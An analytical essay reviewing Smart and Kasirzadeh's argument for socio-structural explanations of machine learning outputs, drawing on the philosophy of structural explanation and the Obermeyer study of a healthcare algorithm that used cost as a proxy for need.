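# Socio-structural explanations in machine learning

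## What Smart and Kasirzadeh claim

Machine learning models produce risk scores, loan decisions and rankings of job applicants, but even the engineers who build them often cannot say in ordinary words why a model gave one output and not another. Most methods in interpretable machine learning, or explainable AI, give model-centric explanations, which refer only to the model's inputs, outputs, weights (the numbers that training sets) or activations (the numbers computed when it runs). Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that these explanations could be insufficient in some socially important domains, and that people may also need a socio-structural explanation, which cites the social structures in which developers built the model and institutions use it. Social structures are the relatively stable institutions, rules, routines and resources that enable and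 limit what people in a given position can do.

One of Smart and Kasirzadeh's examples is a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Suppose it underestimates this risk for one racial group. An analyst who inspects the model may find that it gives heavy weight to a patient's healthcare costs over the past year, and that members of the group tend to have low costs. This finding is useful, but inspecting the weights can't show why their costs are low. If they could not afford the care they needed, their low spending is a sign of untreated illness rather than good health.

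Andrew Smart studies fairness and AI governance at Google. His background is in anthropology, philosophy, cognitive science and brain imaging, according to Google Research's page *Andrew Smart*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, a former visiting faculty member at Google Research. They posted the paper as a preprint in September 2024, and Stone's *Socio-Structural Explanations in ML* announced its publication in the journal *AI & Society*.

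Google's research site lists the paper with a different abstract and only one author, as Kasirzadeh (2024), *Beyond Model Interpretability*. In that version, explaining some outputs "requires appealing to" social structures, and doing so "offers the relevant explanation" of the output. The full paper uses the softer "could require", and says that social structures only "partially explain" outputs. The listing doesn't say when its version was written, but it looks like the older draft because it shares an unusual word, "mathematico-computational", with Kasirzadeh (2022), *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*. Either way, it is fairer to judge the softer wording, because that is what the full paper defends.

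### Explanations that stay with the model

Smart and Kasirzadeh sort model-centric methods partly by how much of a model's behavior they cover. Local explanations cover one output or a few. The most common kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for one output. If a model classifies a picture as a dog, for example, feature attribution might give most of the credit to the pixels around the ears and tail. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, switches inputs on and off in many combinations and averages the change in the output that each input makes. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that some inputs cannot simply be switched off. A loan applicant cannot have *no* salary, so the analyst has to substitute a different salary, and it is unclear which one to pick.

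Counterfactual explanations are also local. They name a change to the input that would have changed the result, for example: "If your income were $5,000 higher, the bank would have approved your loan." To find one, a program searches for an alternative applicant *c* who resembles the real applicant *x* but gets the desired result *T*. In the version that Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduce, it looks for the *c* that minimizes

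λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where *f* is the model, *d* measures the distance between the two applicants, and λ is a weight that the program raises until the model's output is close enough to *T*. Every term refers to the model or to points in its input space. The formula has no place for the reasons why the applicant earns what they earn.

Global explanations describe a model's average behavior. An analyst can use a partial dependence plot to show how the predicted price of a house rises with its size. The analyst sets every house in the data to the same size, runs the model, averages the predictions, and repeats this for the next size.

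Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. In circuit analysis, they might trace the small group of components that together produce the right name at the end of a sentence. In dictionary learning, they break a network's activations down into simpler features, which helps when one neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations.

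### The argument and its limits

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. People give explanations to answer why-questions, so whether an explanation is adequate depends on the question.
2. Some questions about socially important outputs concern groups and their history. Why does the model underestimate the risk for this racial group, rather than get it right?
3. A model-centric explanation can identify the input or internal part behind such a pattern. It does not tell anyone why that input differs between groups, or why the developers chose the label they did (the label is the quantity that they train the model to predict).
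4. So an adequate answer to some of these questions needs a further type of explanation, which cites social structures.

Few people in the field would dispute step 1, which can also favor a simple explanation. Smart and Kasirzadeh agree that for a model that distinguishes cats from dogs, highlighting the influential pixels may be all anyone needs.

A skeptic should challenge step 3, because the output follows by arithmetic from the weights and the input. History explains why the model has these weights and why the patient has this record, but arguably that is different from explaining the output. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms. A view like this would give the skeptic some support, because if the step from input to output is mathematical, social structures can help cause the data and the model but not that step. The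 field is also vague about what it is trying to explain. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, lists this ambiguity first among the problems shared by most interpretability algorithms.

The objection seems right about single outputs but much weaker about patterns. Someone who asks why a model keeps underrating one group's risk wants more than the arithmetic, and the answer "their costs were lower" only raises the question of why they were lower. The objection does show that "third type" is a slightly misleading label. Local and global explanations differ in how much of the model they cover, while a socio-structural explanation differs from both in the causes it cites.

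Smart and Kasirzadeh write that socio-structural explanations are not useful in every situation, and that their value depends on the complexity of the social system, the quality of the data and the goals of the analysis. Producing a rigorous one takes sociological knowledge, which many practitioners lack the training, time or incentives to acquire. The paper contains no procedure for deciding when a case calls for a social explanation, or for telling a good one from a merely plausible one. Smart and Kasirzadeh also suggest that in some applications "perhaps the most important constraints" on a model's behavior lie outside it, but their argument doesn't support this, because none of its four steps ranks constraints by importance.

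### Would better methods make the argument unnecessary?

To further support their argument, Smart and Kasirzadeh describe three weaknesses of existing interpretability methods and write that in certain situations social explanations can improve the "soundness and stability" of explanations in machine learning. This claim is stronger than the four steps need, and it doesn't hold up very well.

Interpretability methods can be fragile, in that a slight change to the input data or the model's parameters can change what they report. A social explanation such as "this group had less access to care" stays true under such changes because it does not depend on the model's details. It would still be true if the model were retrained to treat the group fairly, and it does not make the SHAP values any less fragile.

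Another difficulty is that one output can have several valid explanations. Smart and Kasirzadeh imagine a rejected job applicant for whom one method points to education, a counterfactual points to gender, and SHAP points to a mix of work experience, interview performance and age. *SIDEs* (2024) lists such disagreement among the mounting criticisms of explainable AI, along with unreliability and openness to manipulation. A social explanation adds one more explanation to the applicant's case. It may help people decide where to look, since an auditor who knows the firm rarely promoted women will take the gender result more seriously. Still, which explanation is relevant depends on what the auditor wants to know, and step 1 already covered that.

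The last and most serious weakness is that nobody can guarantee that a post-hoc explanation, one produced after training, is faithful to what the model computes. A general guarantee is unlikely. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that generating explanations both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Social explanation can't fix this, because it relies on a faithful account of the model. The story about unaffordable care explains the readmission scores only if the model relies on past costs. If the attribution was wrong, and the scores depended on distance from the hospital, the story would still be true of society but wouldn't explain the scores.

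So social explanation fixes none of the three. It can keep people from misreading a correct model-centric result, such as when they take low costs to mean good health. This is useful, but it improves the interpretation of the result rather than the method.

Suppose all three weaknesses were removed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the ideal an "ur-explanation", meaning an explanation of a model's behavior in terms of the internal structures it learned. For the readmission model, an ur-explanation would show exactly how past costs enter the score. It might even reveal a link between group and cost, since models generalize by learning regularities that the training data inherits from the world. But it would not settle whether the link arose because the group was healthier or because its members could not pay.

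A person can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, but a tree that splits patients by last year's costs leaves the same question open, so the point doesn't depend on an imaginary method. The central claim therefore holds even if a model is perfectly interpretable. It would probably be stronger without the appeal to fragile and unfaithful methods, which only invites the reply that better tools are coming.

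Kästner and Crook (2024) defend that reply on somewhat different grounds. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, they argue that explainable AI's divide-and-conquer strategy does not show how a trained system works as a whole, and they propose looking further inside it. That makes sense for their purpose, which includes safety, because the history of hospital funding is of little help to an engineer who wants to know what a network will do next.

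### Earlier pluralists and later work

The idea that different people need different explanations was already familiar in 2024. Mittelstadt and colleagues had argued in 2019 that many methods in explainable AI produce something closer to a scientific model than to an everyday explanation. Such a model is a simplified approximation that is reliable locally but can mislead globally. They wrote that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. They used "social" to mean that explaining is an exchange in which the explainer adapts to what the listener believes and wants to know. An explanation can be fully social in this sense without mentioning institutions.

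Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, came closer. Yao took the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analyzing information-processing systems (the problem solved, the procedure, the physical implementation) and added a social level for the role a model plays. This gave four types of explanation, among them "role-explanations", which place a model in its social context to justify its use. People can use them to judge whether a model is fit for its job, whereas Smart and Kasirzadeh want to know how its outputs came about. Yao's best analogy, a plane crash, is closer to their question than this definition is. Recovering the flight recorder is only the start of explaining the crash, because the causes often lie partly with pilots, maintenance crews and operating procedures.

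In an earlier paper, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) compared two explanations for why a woman called Nora, who earns $40,000, fails to get a mortgage. The first, "If Nora's income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan", is easy to interpret. The second, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan", is not, because it assumes that race can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. If history and relations of power make race what it is, it's unclear which alternative Nora to imagine. This is a better reason than fragility to go beyond the model, so it's odd that the 2024 paper gives it so little attention. That paper even includes a counterfactual about a job applicant's gender among the explanations that give "insight into the model's reasoning".

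Kasirzadeh's 2022 paper turned from explanation to fairness. In its example, Mandy, a low-paid single mother, faces eviction in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. The company's loan algorithm satisfies a fairness metric and grants her the maximum loan, which she will probably struggle to repay. The metric concerns who gets loans and doesn't address her problem, which is the housing market. Lin and Chen (2022) made a related case about healthcare in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, describing AI bias as a form of structural injustice.

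Smart and Kasirzadeh's 2024 contribution is fairly narrow. They take a theory of explanation from social philosophy, chiefly from Alan Garfinkel and Sally Haslanger, and apply it to the outputs of models. Earlier writers had used social structure mainly to judge whether a system is just or fit for its role. Smart and Kasirzadeh also use it to help explain why a system produced a given output, so people asking for transparency can ask about social structure too.

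Direct criticism of the paper is scarce, and no published reply from 2025 or 2026 seems to respond to its argument step by step. Related research has continued. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask designers to decide who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) examines whether people can use counterfactuals and SHAP to answer practical questions that matter to them, but these methods still explain a model's prediction for one individual.

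*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) calls for measuring structural injustice, whereas Smart and Kasirzadeh describe it. It also warns that researchers on causality use "structure" for the relations among variables, while theorists of justice use it for the way policies, laws and norms organize a society. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) take the most radical position among the related papers. They suggest that explanations may emerge from the interplay of model, data, tools, interpreters and setting rather than reside within the model. On that view, Smart and Kasirzadeh concede too much, because they accept model-centric explanations as they stand and ask only to add to them.

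## A class graded on a curve: what a structural explanation is

The theory that Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow starts from an example in the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and her original, thoughtful final seems to explain why.

But suppose Bob's final was thoughtful too. Under ordinary grading both of them could get As. Under the curve Bob gets a B or a C, so thoughtfulness can't explain the difference between his grade and Mary's. The better answer is that Mary wrote the best final in the class. That answer compares her with 49 other people, which matters only because of the curve.

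Counting the possible results shows how much the curve changes. If the teacher could give each student any of the three grades, the number of possible grade lists would be

3⁵⁰ ≈ 7.2 × 10²³

With the curve, the teacher can only decide which student gets the A, which 24 get Bs and which 25 get Cs. The number of ways to do that is

50! / (1! · 24! · 25!) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁵

So the curve rules out all but about one in 227 million possible lists of grades. It also makes the grades depend on each other, so if Mary gets an A, none of the other 49 students can. If all 50 students had studied twice as hard, 25 of them would still have got Cs.

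In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) uses the case to show that explanations answer contrast questions, which have the form "Why did this happen rather than that?" A good answer identifies a relevant difference between the two. To explain why Mary rather than Bob got the A, we compare their finals. To explain why Mary rather than Barack Obama got it, we point out that Mary was registered for the class and took the exam. The teacher's decision explains why there was one A rather than ten, and no fact about any student can explain this instead.

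The curve limits the possible grades whichever question people choose to ask. As Haslanger points out, this limit is a feature of the world as well as of the conversation. Someone who has never heard of the curve can ask why Mary got an A and still get a bad answer if it leaves out the curve. But the curve alone can't explain why Mary did better than Bob, which also depends on their finals. A structural explanation of one person's result may therefore still need facts about individuals.

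### Structures that nobody designed

The teacher imposes the curve on purpose and announces it, but nobody sets up most social structures this way. Smart and Kasirzadeh adopt the political theorist Iris Marion Young's definition of social structure. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) includes rules, routines, resources and the physical surroundings that people find in place when they act.

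Young's example is Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. Apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a down payment on a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she no longer has, and she faces homelessness. Nobody sets out to harm her, and a rental agent goes out of his way to help. Young traces Sandy's trouble to the normal operation of housing markets, lending and land-use rules, and to past decisions about where to put highways and rail lines.

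Young also warns against thinking of structures as things separate from people, since they exist only in what people do. For example, people who think of suburbs as safer and more comfortable move there, city neighborhoods lose residents and money, and the belief comes true. Sandy also prefers the suburbs, and her preference contributes to the prices she can't afford.

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, adds incentives to constraints such as rules and walls. Incentives make a course of action easier for some people and harder for others. Every structure both constrains and enables people, so constraint alone isn't unjust. Whether a structure is unjust depends on how it affects people's opportunities, and it can be unjust even if no one has done wrong.

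### Larry and Lisa

Haslanger pictures a structure as a network of positions, such as parent or employee, linked by social relations. Different people can occupy the same position, and the position can explain what its occupant does. She introduces the idea with a dog treat inside a ball. She throws the ball, and it rolls into a gully with the treat still inside. Saying that the treat was in the ball and the ball rolled downhill explains this better than tracing the treat's path inch by inch. That explanation is more stable because it would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or the wind had been stronger. She can also use it to keep the next treat out of the gully.

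Her social example, adapted from Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, is a couple, Larry and Lisa. They have equal talent, education and work experience, and no prejudices about gender roles. When they have a baby, they can't afford decent childcare, and women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn. Suppose Larry makes $40,000 and Lisa $30,000. The family loses $10,000 less a year if Lisa stops working than if Larry does, so it is reasonable for Lisa to cut back. Larry then gains work experience and power in the relationship. Employers see many women do what Lisa did and hesitate to trust women with demanding jobs, which keeps the wage gap going.

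Lisa's position explains why she quit rather than Larry. She wanted what was best for her family, but presumably so did he. Like Mary's thoughtful final, her motive is real but doesn't distinguish her from the person she is being compared with. The explanation also extends to other women. Lisa's neighbor Mona may have had a very different upbringing and temperament, but if she is in the same position she will probably make a similar choice.

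Haslanger thinks structural explanations also reveal injustice. If women give up well-paid work because they prefer to look after children, other people should respect the choice, and the only obvious complaint is about the wage gap. The structural explanation shows that it can be rational for women to make choices that keep them subordinate, which is a worse problem. For example, a wife who earns less and has less work experience has more trouble leaving a bad marriage.

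This is a good reason to look for structural explanations, but it isn't evidence that a particular one is true. Haslanger stipulates that Larry and Lisa are equal. How many real couples resemble them is an empirical question, and preferences may well explain some of the pattern.

Sterken (2018), in *The Structures of Social Structural Explanation*, agrees that Lisa's decision needs a structural explanation but thinks Haslanger's is too broad. In Sterken's version, the relevant facts are that Lisa's own employer pays her the 75% wage, that her community lacks suitable childcare, and that the family can't live on her salary alone. Lisa quits because she has the lower-paid place in this family, and a husband in that place would have faced the same constraints. She might have stayed if she had a better job, which is easy to miss if the explanation cites only gender and the family in general.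 Garfinkel's curve is local in the same way, since one teacher makes it for one class and could easily have made a different one.

Sterken seems right about Lisa. But local explanations, each about one employer and one town, would not explain why the woman so often earns the lower wage, however many we collected. In her reply, *Social Explanation*, Haslanger (2019) holds that the relevance of structure depends on the question and on the interventions under consideration. That removes much of the disagreement. Helping Lisa requires looking at her employer and her town, but explaining why so many more women than men quit requires looking at the broader structure.

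### From wholes to constraints

Haslanger uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes to say how a structure can explain an action that a person chose. If an electrician wires a switch to a light rather than a bell, flipping the switch turns on the light. The flip is the triggering cause, which starts the process and so explains why the light came on now rather than a minute ago. The wiring is the structuring cause, which determines what the process leads to and so explains why the light came on rather than the bell ringing.

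Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In Dretske's computing example, moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In Lisa's case, her decision triggers her departure, while the wage gap and the price of childcare help explain why she decided that way.

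Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, keeps the switch but rejects the idea Haslanger illustrates with the ball, that we explain a thing by the whole it belongs to. In an example Ross takes from Haslanger, Jason loses his factory job because the city cancels the only bus that gets him there by 6 a.m. He is also part of a family, a church and the population of Earth, but none of these explains why he lost his job. The relation between part and whole also doesn't look causal. To test whether one thing causes another, we have to be able to change the first without automatically changing the second, but moving the ball automatically moves the treat inside it.

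Haslanger partly anticipated this objection. She says that being one of a handful of treats would explain almost nothing about where a treat landed, because a handful has no structure. But Jason's family and church do have structure, and they still don't explain why he lost his job. So the objection stands, and something still has to pick out the wholes that matter.

Ross picks them out with a causal test. *X* is a cause of *Y* if, in some background conditions, an intervention that changed *X* would change *Y*. Restoring the bus would have saved Jason's job, so the bus service passes. She then describes social structure as a causal constraint, which is a cause with four further marks:

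1. It limits which outcomes are possible.
2. People usually think of it as external to the process it limits.
3. It is relatively fixed. A public policy usually changes more slowly than a person's mind.
4. It shapes the outcome rather than triggering it.

Structures constrain people to different degrees. If nobody offers a person health insurance, their preferences have no effect on whether they have it. If they can pick from two plans, the structure and their choice both affect the outcome. A structure can also make an option hard without ruling it out, as when the nearest shop with fresh food is a five-mile walk away.

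The second mark is compatible with Young's warning that structures exist only in what people do, because the bus service can be external to Jason without being external to everyone, and Ross accepts that people create structures over longer periods. Ross develops the account for resources and material conditions, and it is much harder to apply to capitalism or patriarchy. Soon notes in the review article *Social structural explanation* that it is doubtful anyone could change one of these while leaving the other causes of an outcome alone. The bus route is a better model for a structural explanation than "capitalism", because we know what changing a bus route would mean.

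### Do structures act only through people's minds?

Individualists hold that explanations of what people do must ultimately refer to their psychological states. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in a 1992 paper that Haslanger quotes, describe the individualist complaint that it is unclear how structures could affect people except by "coming into their consciousness". Lisa quits because she *believes* childcare costs too much. If structures always work this way, an explanation that cites them may just be a roundabout description of what people think and want.

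Haslanger grants that thoughts and desires trigger actions, but argues that structures determine which options people have. She cannot cook idli, a South Indian steamed cake, without an idli steamer, and whether she can get one where she lives doesn't depend on her attitudes alone. Likewise, Lisa's belief that she has few options comes largely from actually having few.

Soon's review distinguishes two kinds of structural explanation. In one kind, structures shape people's minds. Segregated neighborhoods, for instance, produce biased attitudes that help keep the neighborhoods segregated. The individualist has a point about these cases, since norms and ideology are partly in people's heads, which makes it hard to separate the structure from the psychology.

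The other kind does not depend on any particular psychology. When water boils in a closed flask, the flask cracks. Particular molecules crack it, but if they had missed, others would have cracked it. Similarly, white residents may support land-use rules that price out people of color because they are racist, or because they want stable property values and good schools, and segregation continues in either case. The explanation also holds whether Lisa believes in traditional roles or is a feminist who dislikes housework.

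None of this shows that structures can have effects without minds. Lisa still has to care whether her family can pay its bills, and Soon agrees that some beliefs and desires are necessary. But the flask example shows that many different psychologies lead to the same result, which seems enough to defeat the claim that psychology alone explains the result.

### When the thing in the position is a model

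Smart and Kasirzadeh propose to explain a model's behavior by its "place in a *social structure*". But a trained model is an odd fit for one of Haslanger's positions. The structure explains Lisa's decision by making one of her options the sensible choice. This argument from rational choice doesn't carry over to a model that scores loan applicants, because the model has no options to choose among.

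Garfinkel's case is a closer match, since Mary doesn't choose her grade either. Suppose a bank has money for 100 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. A successful applicant gets a loan because she scored among the top 100, just as Mary got the A because her final was the best. But the limit applies to the bank's decisions, and if the model computes each score separately, a stronger applicant can push someone out of the top 100 without changing their score. So explaining who gets the loans doesn't by itself explain the model's outputs.

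A social structure can explain the scores themselves only if it affected the model's training or the records the model receives. Ross's account allows for this, because several of her examples involve things that make no choices, such as a ball in a pinball machine or a signal in a neuron. Her fourth mark fits best, since the arrival of an applicant's record triggers the score, while past lending practices and the developers' choice of label help explain why such a record gets a low score rather than a high one. Dretske's cursor example is a close precedent, but programming isn't a social structure, so someone still has to trace the training back to the institutions behind it.

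The other marks fit less well. Lending practices are external to the model, although training leaves traces of them in its weights. They limit its outputs only in the weaker sense, by making low scores more likely for some groups without making high scores impossible. The third mark is the most doubtful. Institutions change more slowly than a person's mind, but a model's weights may not change at all until someone retrains it. A bank could reform its lending this year and keep using a model trained on its old decisions.

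A structure's influence is easier to trace in a model than in a person. The individualist asks how a structure could affect Lisa except through her mind, but with a model people can look for the route in the training data, the label and the records it receives. The flask example also applies to models. Suppose developers trained a decision tree and a neural network on the same records with the same label, and both underrated the same group. The parameters of either model would explain the shared pattern poorly, and the records and the label would be better candidates. But by Ross's test, past lending practices explain the low scores only if different practices would have led to different scores.

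## The healthcare algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Smart and Kasirzadeh's main example is a real algorithm, studied by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It chooses patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so American health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

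The model uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to produce a risk score for the next year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at this hospital between 2013 and 2015.

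At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

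Yet the model did predict patients' total medical costs in the following year, as its developers had trained it to do. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A simple comparison of average costs would have hidden this difference, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

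An invented example shows why a more accurate model wouldn't have helped. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year, and a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same number of conditions. A Black patient with 4 conditions then costs

4 × $2,000 − $1,800 = $6,200

and a White patient who costs $6,200 has 6,200 / 2,000 = 3.1 conditions. A perfect cost predictor gives these two patients the same score. Black patients always need 0.9 more conditions to reach any given score, and more data or a bigger network would only reproduce that gap more exactly.

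### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last the number of active chronic conditions. They tested the models on the held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

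| Label | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback if the program is meant to save money.

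The 26.7% is a better guide to the effect of a new label than the 46.5% from the simulation. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict. The swaps also went in only one direction, so sicker White patients below the cutoff never moved up.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores.

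Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model's setup. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

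### Four questions about the scores

"Why did the algorithm discriminate?" runs together several contrast questions, and they have different answers.

The model's weights and the patients' claims are enough to explain why a particular patient scored at the 90th percentile rather than the 97th, without mentioning hospitals or history. Feature attribution can summarize this explanation.

Black patients score lower than equally sick White patients because the developers trained the model to predict cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients with the same illnesses. Feature attribution would not reveal the label, because the label isn't an input. Smart and Kasirzadeh blur this distinction between label and input when they write that a model-centric explanation would point to "the cost feature". Past costs were among the inputs, but deleting them would not have changed what the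 model learned to predict, and the remaining inputs, such as procedures and medications, also reflect how much care a patient received. Elsewhere they say that the algorithm predicted cost, but they also write that it "interprets these lower costs as lower needs". The model only predicted costs, which it did fairly well, and people treated those predictions as a measure of need.

Social structure matters most in explaining why the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. All the patients had insurance, so inability to pay for insurance can't be the reason, whereas in Smart and Kasirzadeh's readmission example a group could not afford adequate care. Poverty can still keep insured people away from doctors, for instance if they live far from a clinic, have no car, or can't leave work or children. Race can also matter apart from poverty, through discrimination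 or distrust. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an Oakland trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. But they take these explanations from earlier research and don't measure how much each contributes at this hospital, so the most structural part of the explanation has the least direct evidence.

The industry predicts cost rather than illness partly because insurance claims record costs precisely, whereas there is no single measure of health. The programs also aim partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs, so a company that switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse. Hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar models. This is a structural explanation of the kind Young gives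 for Sandy's housing trouble, in which reasonable choices add up to a bad result that no one intended. Smart and Kasirzadeh instead attribute the choice of cost to "a fundamental misunderstanding of the relationship between costs and needs". Oddly, that is an individualistic explanation, and it misses the incentives.

### Constraints and the cutoff

By Ross's causal test, the label helps explain the racial gap, because changing the label changed the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues could not run the same experiment on spending, but the invented example suggests that equalizing spending would also change the gap, since equally sick patients would get equal scores without the $1,800 difference.

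The spending gap has most of Ross's four marks of a constraint. It is external to the model, researchers had known about it for at least two decades by 2019, and it shapes scores that each patient's claims trigger. But it limits the scores only weakly, because many Black patients still got high ones. The cost label is a stronger limit, because a cost predictor will misjudge need wherever spending doesn't match it, no matter how well developers train the predictor. The label isn't very fixed, though, and the manufacturer tried a new one soon after the researchers contacted it. The industry's habit of predicting cost was much harder to change, so it is a better candidate for a social structure than one company's label.

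The 97th-percentile cutoff works like a grading curve, because it selects about 3% of patients however sick they are. Training the algorithm to predict a different label changes which patients get places, but not the number of places, since the supply of nurses and appointments stays the same.

### Was a technical audit enough?

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with health records, and a new label removed most of it. They didn't need a theory of social structure or an explanation of why spending differs. Someone could accept everything Smart and Kasirzadeh write about racism in healthcare and still think a good data audit is enough. I think this is the hardest objection to their paper to answer, because it comes from the paper's own main case.

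Later tools strengthen the objection. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) present AEquity, a metric that estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in a group of patients. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on samples of different sizes and track how the error changes. If a label puts Black and White patients in the same high-risk category but the metric differs between them, the label probably selects different kinds of people in each group.

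Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to the Obermeyer case with only 1,024 patients. Among high-risk patients, the races differed by 0.47 on AEquity's metric when the label was total cost. The metric is a base-2 logarithm of sample size, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. AEquity flagged the cost label without any information about why spending differs. For low-risk patients, the differences shrank under the health label but didn't disappear.

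An audit can also show which patients a score's errors affect. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions. The prediction was accurate on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, and too high for healthier patients. Black patients were more often in the sicker group, which contained 49% of their records and 33% of White patients' records. Within that group, the prediction also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

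The objection is right about finding and reducing the bias, but people still had to make several judgments that statistics could not settle. They had to decide to compare patients by race, decide whom to count as Black, and think of using chronic conditions as a label. AEquity can compare candidate labels but can't generate them, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that getting good new ones takes domain expertise. Modenesi and colleagues likewise note that an audit can't detect bias in the outcome it uses as its standard, and that theirs worked only because a better outcome than cost was available.

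Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test of whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one, such as race. This test also depends on human judgment, because someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. An auditor could have used it to compare how well the healthcare algorithm predicted illness and cost, but only after starting to suspect that cost was a problem.

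The label with the smallest difference between groups can be the wrong one for a model's purpose. In data from a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller racial difference for death within five years than for death within one year, so they trained a model on the five-year label. That label may suit a study of long-term health, but not a hospice looking for people in their last year of life.

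The number of chronic conditions is not the same as need either. The hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and it assumes these are the sickest. The count may also miss illness in the patients whom the cost label underrated. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a negative label can mean nobody tested the patient. In Obermeyer's data, Black patients were sicker but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, a model trained on diagnoses would underrate those patients and still pass an audit that used the same diagnoses.

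This is the best reply to the objection, because an auditor who knows why spending differs has a reason to distrust diagnoses as well as costs, and can check the diagnoses against something else. Social explanation can therefore help people find further biases, even though it wasn't needed to find the first.

Adebamowo and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label. A check on whether cost measures the use of care would have approved it, but an ordinary check of cost against patients' health, like Obermeyer's, could have exposed the problem with using cost to measure need.

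### Measuring structure directly

AEquity can't confirm that poor access to care causes a difference if the data contain nothing about access. Gulamali and colleagues suggest adding such information. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a position paper that Kasirzadeh co-wrote, proposes doing this throughout fairness research.

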